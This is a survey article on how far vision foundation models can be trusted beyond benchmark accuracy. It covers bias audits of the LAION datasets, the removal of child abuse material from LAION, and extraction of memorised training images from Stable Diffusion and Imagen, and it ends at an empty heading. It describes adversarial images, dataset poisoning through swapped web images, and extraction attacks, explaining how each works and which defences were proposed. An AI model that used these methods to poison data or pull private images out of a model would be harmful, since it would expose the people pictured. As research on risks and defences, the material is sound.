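# Trustworthiness of Vision Foundation Models Beyond Benchmark Accuracy

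## What vision foundation models are and what accuracy leaves out

A vision foundation model is a large model trained on broad image data, often with text, and reused for many visual tasks. The same model may sort photographs and also be part of programs that answer questions about medical scans or draw pictures from written descriptions. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as a base that others adapt.

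Developers mostly compare these models by accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. A high score does not show whether an altered image can fool the model, whether the model outputs pictures from its training data, whether it depicts people in stereotyped ways, or whether it helps someone abuse a stranger's photograph. It also does not show which of these problems shrink as models become more capable, which grow, and which depend on something else.

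### Four kinds of model and their training

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other systems use in place of the picture. The best-known encoders belong to the CLIP family, which began at OpenAI. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step embeds the images and texts in a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their case) and computes the similarity of all N × N image-text combinations. Training increases the similarity of the N true pairs and decreases that of the N² − N mismatches. Researchers call this contrastive training, and it needs no one to label the images by hand.

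Once the model is trained, a user can classify a photograph by embedding the names of the candidate classes as text and picking the name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

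SigLIP, a later family of models from Google, keeps this design but judges each image-text pair separately as a match or not. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added a captioning task and drew on a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages.

Self-supervised encoders learn from images without text. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built an automatic pipeline to assemble a curated image collection, trained a model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights), and then distilled that model into smaller ones. Tschannen and colleagues used the DINO family's training tasks for the last fifth of SigLIP 2's training. In their description, a "student" copy of the network receives a small crop of an image, or the whole image with half its patches masked, and is trained to reproduce the embedding that a "teacher" copy produces from the whole image.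 The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2's successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025), scales up both the data and the model.

Image generators work in the other direction, turning text into pictures. Most are diffusion models. Training adds noise to images in controlled steps, and the network learns to reverse those steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and gradually removes it, guided by the prompt. Autoregressive generators work more like language models. An encoder first converts each image into a sequence of visual tokens, which are codes from a fixed set, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 4, GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image among recent generators.

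A vision-language model (VLM) joins a vision encoder to a language model so that it can give text answers about images. A projector, a small network between the two, converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 VLMs from 70 encoders and three small language models, using a common two-stage recipe. They first trained only the projector, then trained the projector and the language model together. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages, meaning that its weights stayed fixed.

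### Why one flawed encoder matters to many systems

Freezing the encoder saves compute, and Tschannen and colleagues report essentially no loss of quality. But if a frozen encoder gives two different scenes nearly the same embedding, the language model that receives it has almost no information to tell them apart. Bommasani and colleagues described the general problem in 2021 and called it homogenisation. When many applications rely on a few models, each flaw in those models becomes a single point of failure.

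The field has settled on a few encoders. *Scope* (2025) describes contrastive encoders as the most popular choice for VLMs, and notes that the encoder in the Qwen-VL series started from CLIP's weights. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) attribute many VLMs' difficulty with left, right, behind and under partly to these encoders, because contrastive training rewards matching a picture's overall meaning and puts little weight on layout. They tested several encoders in the same VLM design, LLaVA-1.5. Replacing CLIP with AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict image patches as well as text, raised the score on a counting test from 0.468 to 0.739 but lowered the score on a test of fine visual patterns from 0.577 to 0.513.

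Security flaws spread the same way. *Robust CLIP* (2024) showed that altered images could fool VLMs that shared a non-robust encoder, regardless of which language model they used, and proposed a hardened encoder. But the hardened CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases when *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on difficult but natural variations in images.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured bias by how closely an encoder placed images of faces to pleasant or unpleasant words, then checked which words the model retrieved for each face. Across 114 analyses, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.83. They acknowledge that this does not fully establish causation. Bias also carries over most easily in retrieval, because the results come directly from the embedding, with no language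 model in between.

An encoder's flaws affect the final answer less predictably when a language model processes its output. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) traced adversarial images through a VLM and found that the encoder's output was about equally corrupted whether or not the final answer changed. The difference arose in the language model. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) corrected one component at a time for gender bias. Correcting the vision encoder closed the gender gap in CLIP, but in PaliGemma 2, a VLM from Google, most of the gap came from the text side. A shared encoder therefore exposes every system built on it to the same flaw, though the rest of the system affects how much of that flaw users see. Some newer VLMs, discussed in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), have no separate encoder, so the argument that they share flaws has to rest on shared training data.

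### What an average hides

Suppose that 95% of test images show an object against its usual background, and that a model gets 98% of them right. On the other 5%, where the background is unusual and therefore misleading, it gets 40% right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. Someone who saw only that figure would think the model was nearly finished, though it fails on most images with misleading backgrounds.

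Worst-group accuracy exposes the problem. The tester divides the images into groups and reports the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group, here 40%. According to *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), this measure became the standard for reliance on misleading cues largely through two datasets, one of them Waterbirds. Waterbirds consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of birds have the expected background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a water bird on land.

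Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested both specialised classifiers and foundation models on Waterbirds. An ordinary classifier trained on the full set averaged 93.6%, with 74.9% in its worst group. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 60.0% and fell to 31.5% in its worst group, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Qwen3-VL, a recent VLM, averaged 86.5% and scored 70.6% in its worst group, a gap of about 16 points even though the prompt told it to ignore the background. Averages can also rank methods in the wrong order. Of two training methods designed to reduce the problem, one was half a point better on average accuracy but 8.5 points worse in the worst group.

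Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has thought to define, and researchers may misread the reason for a low score. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark on which CLIP's errors had been attributed to backgrounds and found that viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar categories explained much of the drop in accuracy.

Some groups of images differ in ways people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and file compression leave in pixels. These traces correlate with content. In a web-scale collection, for instance, photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In a controlled experiment, the team recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own compression setting. As they strengthened this link between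 class and compression, the network trained on the images did worse on ordinary test images but better on test images with the same link. A benchmark that resembled the training data would therefore have recorded the defect as an improvement. Training with the random changes to colour, blur and greyscale that DINOv2 uses made a network far less sensitive to the traces.

Accuracy is not a very good guide to usefulness. Yang, Tang and colleagues ranked their 70 encoders by a standard accuracy test and by the performance of the VLMs built on them. The rank correlation was only between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the language model.

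### Four risks and how researchers measure them

In *Trustworthy Large Models in Vision*, an early overview, Guo, Xu and Liu (2023) sorted the concerns into human misuse, vulnerability to attack, inherent issues (copyright, privacy, bias and hallucination) and poor interpretability. They urged the field to shift its focus from raising accuracy to establishing trust. Later work divides the subject differently. The 2026 survey by Yang, Han and colleagues excludes deliberate misuse, while Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, score truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. Four risks recur under different names, and each has at least one usable measure.

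| Risk | What goes wrong | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses the model's ordinary abilities to harm others | Harmful generation rate: the share of harmful requests that yield harmful output, as judged by a rater or another model |
| Adversarial vulnerability | An altered image makes the model err, though a person still sees the same content | Attack success rate: the share of initially correct answers that become wrong |
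| Memorisation | The model stores a training image so closely that it can output a near-copy | The number of training images that researchers recover, or how reliably they can judge whether an image was in the training set |
| Bias | The model serves some groups worse, or ties them to stereotypes | Worst-group accuracy, or the skew in the people it depicts and the associations it makes |

Each of these measures can mislead. A generator that refuses every request has a harmful generation rate of zero but is useless, and Huang and colleagues found models whose excessive caution made them less useful. Attack success rate counts only answers that were right before the attack. A model with 90% accuracy and a 50% attack success rate therefore gets 45% right under attack, while one with 80% accuracy and a 20% rate gets 64% right, so the less accurate model is more reliable under attack. Fairness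 scores can also mislead, because a generator that diversifies the people in every picture will do so even when this contradicts the historical facts in the prompt, which researchers call over-correction.

These measures can also change independently of accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2 at the same size and resolution, and found that ImageNet accuracy rose modestly, from 80.5% to 82.5%. Representation bias, the tendency to link random objects with one gender, fell from 35.5% to 7.3%. SigLIP linked random images with men rather than women more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for SigLIP 2. Tschannen and colleagues credit filters on the training data, which is plausible, but they also changed much else in the training.

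### Three meanings of "risk grows with capability"

The best-known early statement that risk rises with capability concerns misuse. Bommasani and colleagues predicted in 2021 that advances in generative models would let people make "high-quality, cheap, and personalized content for harmful purposes". They cited Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who left public life for months after someone put her face into a pornographic video, and argued that future models would need less skill and money to produce the same result. They also expected the same abilities to make models good at detecting harmful content. They based these forecasts on cases known at the time and did not compare weaker and stronger image generators.

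The claim that risk grows with capability also conflates three quantities that need not change together. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage each success does. The claim can mean that the failure rate rises, that each failure does more harm, or that people use the model more while the failure rate stays the same. Suppose a new image generator complies with 5% of harmful requests, while its predecessor complied with 10%. If harmful requests triple because the new model is easier to use, it produces 50% more harmful images than the old one even though its failure rate has halved. If those images are also more convincing, the damage grows further.

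On this reading, the 2021 forecast is mainly about the damage per image, which rises with better quality, and the number of attempts, which rises with lower cost. Neither change implies that stronger models refuse less often. Use can grow fast. Yang, Han and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in under three months and DeepSeek-R1 in one month.

For bias, by contrast, the dispute is about the rate itself. The findings appear to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Tschannen and colleagues found less representation bias in larger models. Ghate and colleagues found that larger and better models carried more of their internal bias into retrieval, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of 131 CLIP models, found that more biased models often performed better. A model can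 link fewer random objects with men and still more faithfully reproduce the associations it has, so there is probably no single answer about "bias" in general.

The kinds of evidence differ in which of the three quantities they measure. Audits of training data measure none of them directly, because they show what a model could have learned but not what it did learn. Extraction attacks prove that a model stored particular images and give a lower bound on how many. Theory and controlled training runs can isolate a cause, but under assumptions that commercial models may not meet. Attack experiments, output audits and benchmarks estimate failure rates only for the attacks and prompts that the researchers chose. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because a better one may exist. Comparisons of models of different sizes are the most direct evidence about capability, provided that the training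 data and filters stay the same. Only records of deployed systems document harm to actual people, but they can't give a rate because they usually don't count all the attempts. Trials of mitigations change one thing and measure again, so they are the best test of whether a risk depends on a developer's choices rather than on capability.

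## Audits of training images and captions

Outsiders can rarely inspect the data used to train large vision models, because most developers keep it private. The main exception is LAION, a non-profit. It published LAION-400M, with about 400 million image-caption pairs, and later LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion. Much of what researchers know about web-scale training images comes from these two datasets.

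### How LAION collected its pairs

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software found images with alt-text, the short description that a website supplies for screen readers and search engines. It downloaded each image and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. One of OpenAI's CLIP models then embedded the image and the text, and the software computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To be kept, English pairs had to reach 0.28 and all others 0.26. This step removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion pairs. The remaining English pairs make up LAION-2B-en, which contains 2.32 billion pairs.

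This kind of filter tests only whether an older model scores a caption as a good match for its image. It doesn't test whether the caption is true or decent, and a model that has learned a prejudice may give a prejudiced caption a high score. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) gives four examples, all photographs of Black people paired with the sentence "A photo of a criminal". A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored all four pairs below 0.28, but one trained on LAION-2B-en scored them above 0.28, so they would have passed LAION's filter if it had used the second model.

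LAION also scored each image for how likely it was to be pornographic or otherwise "not safe for work", and flagged about 3% of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged offensive material but left it in the dataset so that researchers could study it. They recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks. The developers of Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used image generators, trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

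An auditor with access to a dataset can search its captions, count who appears in its images, compare its files with lists of known illegal images, and relate the findings to the behaviour of models trained on it. If the dataset is closed, the auditor can only query the finished model. *On Hate Scaling Laws* ran a face-labelling test on OpenAI's CLIP, and the model assigned an offensive label to nearly 87% of the faces. Because CLIP's training pairs are private, nobody outside OpenAI could look for the images and captions responsible. The best-documented faults are therefore in the most open datasets, and the lack of similar findings about private datasets is not evidence that they are cleaner.

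### Missing, altered and repeated images

LAION distributes links to images rather than the images themselves, and some of those links stop working over time. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a copy downloaded in September 2022, which still had 90.7% of the original pairs. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried 1,004,277 links from a later release and obtained 464,161 images, or 46%. Audits of LAION from different years therefore describe different collections, and the surviving images may not be a random sample of the originals.

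The picture behind a live link can also change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that whoever controls a web address can replace the image there after the list of links is published. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards then receives the new image with the old caption. This is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Earlier research had shown that poisoning a very small share of the data can teach a model particular mistakes. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash for every image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can reject altered files, but this check also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. They alerted the maintainers of ten datasets, six of which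 adopted such checks.

Many of the images in LAION's English subset are duplicates. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, compressed the subset's CLIP embeddings so that a single machine could search them all, then looked for images with nearly identical embeddings. They estimated that roughly 700 million images, almost a third of the subset, were duplicates. Comparing the uncompressed embeddings confirmed about 91% of the duplicates they flagged. That check still relies on CLIP to measure similarity, but Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, later reported that around 500 million images were identical files, a count that doesn't depend on CLIP. The subset therefore contains far fewer than two billion distinct images, and a generator is more likely to copy images that are repeated in its training data.

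### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published by the Stanford Internet Observatory in December, reports a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Most US institutions may not legally view such material, so the team worked with fingerprints of the images.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes how Thiel took links that LAION's own classifier had scored as unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool. PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which is meant to identify a picture even after someone resizes or recompresses it, and compares it with a database of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can view such material, checked the matches. The team then looked for images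 with embeddings close to those of confirmed matches. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, this search started from 27 matches and produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 more images among them, 43 of them distinct. In total, the team counted 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

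LAION withdrew its datasets immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. To clean the data, LAION compared its images and links with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations, as well as hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). It didn't need to open the images because it had computed a hash for each one in 2023 to defend against the tampering that Carlini and colleagues described. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries so that nobody could identify the illegal ones by comparing the old and new lists.

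The two organisations disagree about the true number. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of those links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of "many thousands". Thiel's report calls its own count a significant undercount because the hash databases are incomplete and many images had already gone offline. LAION's figure is an upper bound only for material that the child-protection organisations already knew about, and neither count measures how much unknown material the set contained. LAION also matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies of known images.

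LAION also reported that nearly all the matches had an unsafe score above 0.95 on its own scale, and most scored above 0.99. Filtering by score before release could therefore have removed nearly all of them. Schuhmann and colleagues had published such scores with the original dataset but left the filtering to users. The stricter of the two cleaned versions drops everything scored above 0.45, about 3% of the data.

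The effect on models trained with this material is less clear. Thiel's report says that the images probably influenced the models' outputs, but that a model can also combine what it learned separately about sexual content and about children. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset. The presence of the images harms the victims regardless of what a model outputs. Fortune (2023) reported that the observatory urged anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned.

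Small datasets can have the same problem. Researchers use NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images, to build nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images there that the charity knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. That is about one in a thousand, compared with one in 2.6 million for the links that LAION removed. The two searches used different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but definitions alone can't explain such a large difference. NudeNet's makers gathered some of its images from adult websites, and a dataset's source evidently matters more here than its size.

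### Who appears in LAION-400M, and beside which words

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in their whole copy of LAION-400M. First, an object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. A human annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. The team then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

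To label gender, they had three VLMs sort 3 million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They kept 100,000 examples, nearly all of which had been given the same label by all three models, and used these to train a SigLIP-based classifier, which then labelled the full set. They labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, using seven categories and starting from images whose captions contained words associated with each group, such as country names.

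About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes received no racial label. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, who looked only at faces in LAION-5B, put the White share at 50 to 60%. The two results are compatible because White people made up more than half of the boxes that Girrbach and colleagues could label by race.

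Girrbach and colleagues next collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole set. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-related images. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about triple, and that of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower. White people are so numerous in the set that they are probably still the largest group in the crime-related images, but a model trained on this data would still learn from pairs that link crime words to Middle Eastern and Black people disproportionately often. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest figure for any group. The figure was 33% for men and 21% for women.

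These counts show only that a person and a word occur together. Someone in a photo whose caption includes "murder" may be a suspect, a victim or a lawyer. The classifiers' labels could also inflate some of the associations between groups and words. Girrbach and colleagues found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the race classifier similarly relies on setting, it may be more likely to label a blurred figure in a war photograph as Middle Eastern.

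The labels record how people look to a classifier, not who they are. Girrbach and colleagues tested the labels by having two people label 648 of the images and measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the human annotators, and was only 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but there is no firm truth for it to match. Its gender labels allow only male and female, and its racial categories mix race with ethnicity, which the team acknowledges is inconsistent. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) argues that developers should be open about the assumptions behind such categories.

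Audit results also depend on the classifier used. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two common face classifiers on the same 79,902 faces. One classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male, the other more than 70%. Black women were slightly overrepresented according to one classifier and underrepresented according to the other. The sampling error was at most about half a percentage point, so a larger sample would not resolve these differences. With both classifiers, the main imbalances were towards men, White people and adults aged 20 to 39, and these conclusions are more reliable than any exact percentage.

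### How well captions predict a model's bias

Because the labels were complete, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether skewed data is associated with skewed models. They used lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they measured the data's bias as the proportion of images showing women among those that showed only women or only men.

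They measured CLIP's bias for a word as

d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities.

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated about 100 pictures per word and calculated the share that showed women. They then fitted a straight line, model bias = a + b × data bias, across more than 2,000 words. The line's R², the share of the variation in model bias that it accounts for, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which photographs they used to represent women and men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. They therefore summarize that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

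This R² describes differences between words. Suppose women appear in 20% of the data's "sailor" images and 80% of its "nurse" images. A high R² means that the model also leans further towards women for "nurse" than for "sailor", and that such comparisons hold across the whole list. It does not mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias, and it does not measure whether the model exaggerates the data's skew. If every skew in the model doubled, b would double and R² would stay the same. If the model leaned towards men by the same extra amount for every word, only a would change.

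The fit also doesn't show that the training data caused the bias. The same social patterns shape nearly all text and images on the web, so counts from a collection the model never trained on might predict its bias almost as well. The Stable Diffusion result comes close to showing this, because the counts came from LAION-400M while the models had trained on parts of LAION-5B. Those models also process prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which brings in associations from a private dataset. One of the three VLMs that helped label the training images also labelled the generated ones, so making the same mistakes on both sets could raise the correlation. This effect is probably small, since the human check found no confusion between men and women.

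Training data is still the most likely source of much of the bias, because a model has to learn its associations from somewhere. To prove this, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on the original image-caption pairs and once on a rebalanced set. Girrbach and colleagues could not draw a conclusion even about correlation for race, because too few of the words occurred with people who were not White.

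### What changed as the dataset grew

LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en come from the same archive through similar pipelines, so comparing them is a rough test of whether data quality falls as a dataset grows. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger. The share rated more likely than not to be hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, a relative increase of 15%, or about one extra caption in every 2,200. The paper reports a deliberately cautious increase of "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the smaller set's margin of error with the bottom of the larger set's.

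The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION had also lowered the similarity cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that this and the use of lower-quality parts of the archive may have contributed. The exact rates depend on how the one detector they used scores text. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a partisan headline about taxes and "illegal immigrants". LAION's safety score is based only on the image, and about 0.24% of the captions in the sample that were paired with images rated safe were still probably hateful. Some inoffensive photographs had captions describing sexual violence against women. A developer who wants to remove such pairs has to filter the text as well.

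In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues compared 14 versions of CLIP, trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en, using portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender from a fixed list. Each model assigned each face one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The paper reports that, with more training data, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger models, and fell by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. These are evidently percentage points, given the underlying shares for Black men. The figures for the largest model, ViT-L/14, come from *On Hate Scaling Laws*, which used the same test.

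| Model | Parameters | Black men labelled "criminal", trained on LAION-400M | Same, trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | about 150 million | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | about 151 million | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | about 428 million | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The jump in the last row is alarming, particularly because the model's ImageNet accuracy rose over the same step, from 73.9% to 75.4%. But the table does not show that larger models are generally worse. With the smaller dataset, the large model made this error far less often than the small ones, and with the larger dataset its rate rose to within their range.

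The test exaggerates the rates. Seven of the eight labels are insulting, and people seldom caption a portrait with the eighth, "human being". ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M also labelled 63% of White men as criminals. With the larger dataset, that rate fell to 27%, but the rate for Black men fell by a similar amount, so the gap narrowed only from 26 points to 23. Since the test records only the closest label, a slight shift in the embeddings can move many faces from "suspicious person" to "criminal".

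In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the snap judgements people make about character from faces. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely its pattern of judgements resembled that of humans, including in subtler biases.

Neither comparison by Birhane and colleagues isolates the effect of dataset size. The models trained on LAION-2B-en used image-caption pairs that had passed a looser filter, and most of them also trained for longer. The large model processed about 32 billion examples, counting repeats, while its counterpart processed about 13 billion. Isolating the effect of size would require training the same architectures on more data with the same filter and length of training.

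## Extraction of training images from released generators

Audits of training data can't show whether a generator has stored a particular picture, so researchers try to extract it from the trained model. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) recovered more than a hundred training images this way. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, Stable Diffusion returned an almost exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait.

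An attacker might have one of three goals. In extraction, the attacker recovers a training image almost exactly. In reconstruction, the attacker already has part of the image and recovers the rest. In membership inference, the attacker has a complete image and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Extraction is the hardest and the most damaging to privacy.

### What counts as a copy

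Researchers who study language models can ask whether a model repeats a passage word for word. The same test is useless for high-resolution pictures, because two files can look identical to a person and still differ in most of their pixel values. Saving a photograph in a more compressed format is enough to cause this. Nasr and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two images are:

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ d )

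Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th pixel values of the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values in each image. Identical images have a distance of 0. A medium-quality JPEG copy of a picture is about 0.02 from the original on average, and the generated portrait of Lotz was 0.031 from the original.

Under their definition, an image x is extractable if some efficient algorithm can use the model to produce an image within a chosen distance δ of x. The algorithm must not receive x as input, since it could then return x without using the model.

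Their second definition accounts for repetition. An image is eidetically memorised for a given k if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within δ of it. If a private snapshot that appears once in the training data and a company logo that appears 1,000 times are both extractable, the snapshot is memorised even for k = 1, but the logo only for k of 1,000 or more. Low values of k matter most for privacy, because few people's photographs appear hundreds of times on the web. Memorisation at high k is less surprising but can still be a problem if the repeated image is under copyright.

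The definition leaves out some outputs that people might reasonably object to. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, but the example that Nasr and colleagues examined was more than 0.3 from every training image, so it doesn't count as memorised. The distance can also be small between pictures of different objects on the same grey background, because most of their pixels agree. To avoid such false matches when comparing generated pictures, the team cut each one into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles and used the largest distance.

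### The attack on Stable Diffusion

The team attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images. They began with images that the training set repeats, because these are the most likely to be memorised. They found them by comparing CLIP embeddings, much as Webster and colleagues did with LAION's English subset. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 images per prompt, 175 million in all.

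To pick out the copies, the team used the fact that a diffusion model starts from random noise. Different noise normally produces a different picture, even with the same prompt, so if many starting points produce almost the same picture, the model has probably memorised it. For each caption, the team looked for a group of at least ten generated pictures in which every pair was nearly identical. Requiring a group of ten gave fewer false alarms than looking for matching pairs.

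An attacker could carry out this step by sending prompts and collecting the generated images, without access to the model's weights or to the training images for comparison. The attacker would need to know some training captions, and in this experiment the researchers also used the training set to choose which captions to try. They describe the result as a worst-case test.

The researchers ranked the suspected copies, compared them with the real training images, and found 94 within a distance of 0.15. They also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked images by eye and found 13 more near-copies that the distance measure had missed. The paper reports a total of 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. The 50 highest-ranked images were all memorised, and when the list was long enough to include every copy found, more than half of the images on it were genuine copies.

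Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Another 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use. Another 61% carried no notice, though the terms of the host website might still have protected these images. A few had licences that allow copying only if the creator is credited, and a generator does not supply that credit.

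Most of the recovered images appeared at least 100 times in the training set. A hundred copies still make up less than one in a million training examples, so a developer browsing the data would be unlikely to notice them. The result confirms that repetition, which is common in LAION's data, makes extraction much easier. It provides little evidence about images that appear only once or twice, because the team deliberately chose the most repeated ones.

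The 109 images are a minimum, because the captions covered about 0.2% of the training images and the team used a faster generation method that slightly lowers picture quality. The figure also does not measure an ordinary user's chance of receiving a copy, since most users do not type the exact caption of a heavily repeated web image or need to generate 500 pictures from it.

### Imagen and the problem of comparing rates

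Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Its developers had written that they "do not find over-fitting to be an issue", meaning they saw no sign that the model fit its training images at the expense of new ones. That judgement concerns performance over many images, and a model can perform well overall while storing a few images almost exactly. Nasr's team used the captions of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated training images, again generating 500 pictures for each, and identified 23 training images.

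The success rates look very different:

- Stable Diffusion: 109 ÷ 350,000 = 0.03%
- Imagen: 23 ÷ 1,000 = 2.3%

The two headline rates can't show which model memorises more. Imagen's is about 74 times as high as Stable Diffusion's, and Nasr and colleagues call it significantly higher, but they tried only the top 1,000 captions for Imagen, where memorisation is most likely, and went 350 times further down the list for Stable Diffusion. A fairer comparison would use the top 1,000 for both. Stable Diffusion's rate there would be 10.9%, well above Imagen's, if all 109 of its copies came from those captions, and 1% if only ten did. Even with the same cutoff, the thousandth most repeated image in one training set may have far more copies than the thousandth in the other.

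A smaller experiment avoids part of this problem. The team looked for outliers, images unlike anything else in the training set, by measuring each image's average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP embedding space. They extracted three of the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set and none of the 10,000 most unusual in Stable Diffusion's. A difference of three against zero in the top 500 for each model could easily be chance, but the further 9,500 failures on Stable Diffusion make a real difference more likely.

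The three outliers matter for another reason. Each appeared only once in Imagen's training set, so removing duplicates would not have protected them.

Nasr and colleagues think Imagen memorised more because it is larger, and add that it was trained for longer on a smaller dataset. Any of these could explain the difference. The team then trained hundreds of small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, to study the causes separately.

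### Membership inference and autoregressive generators

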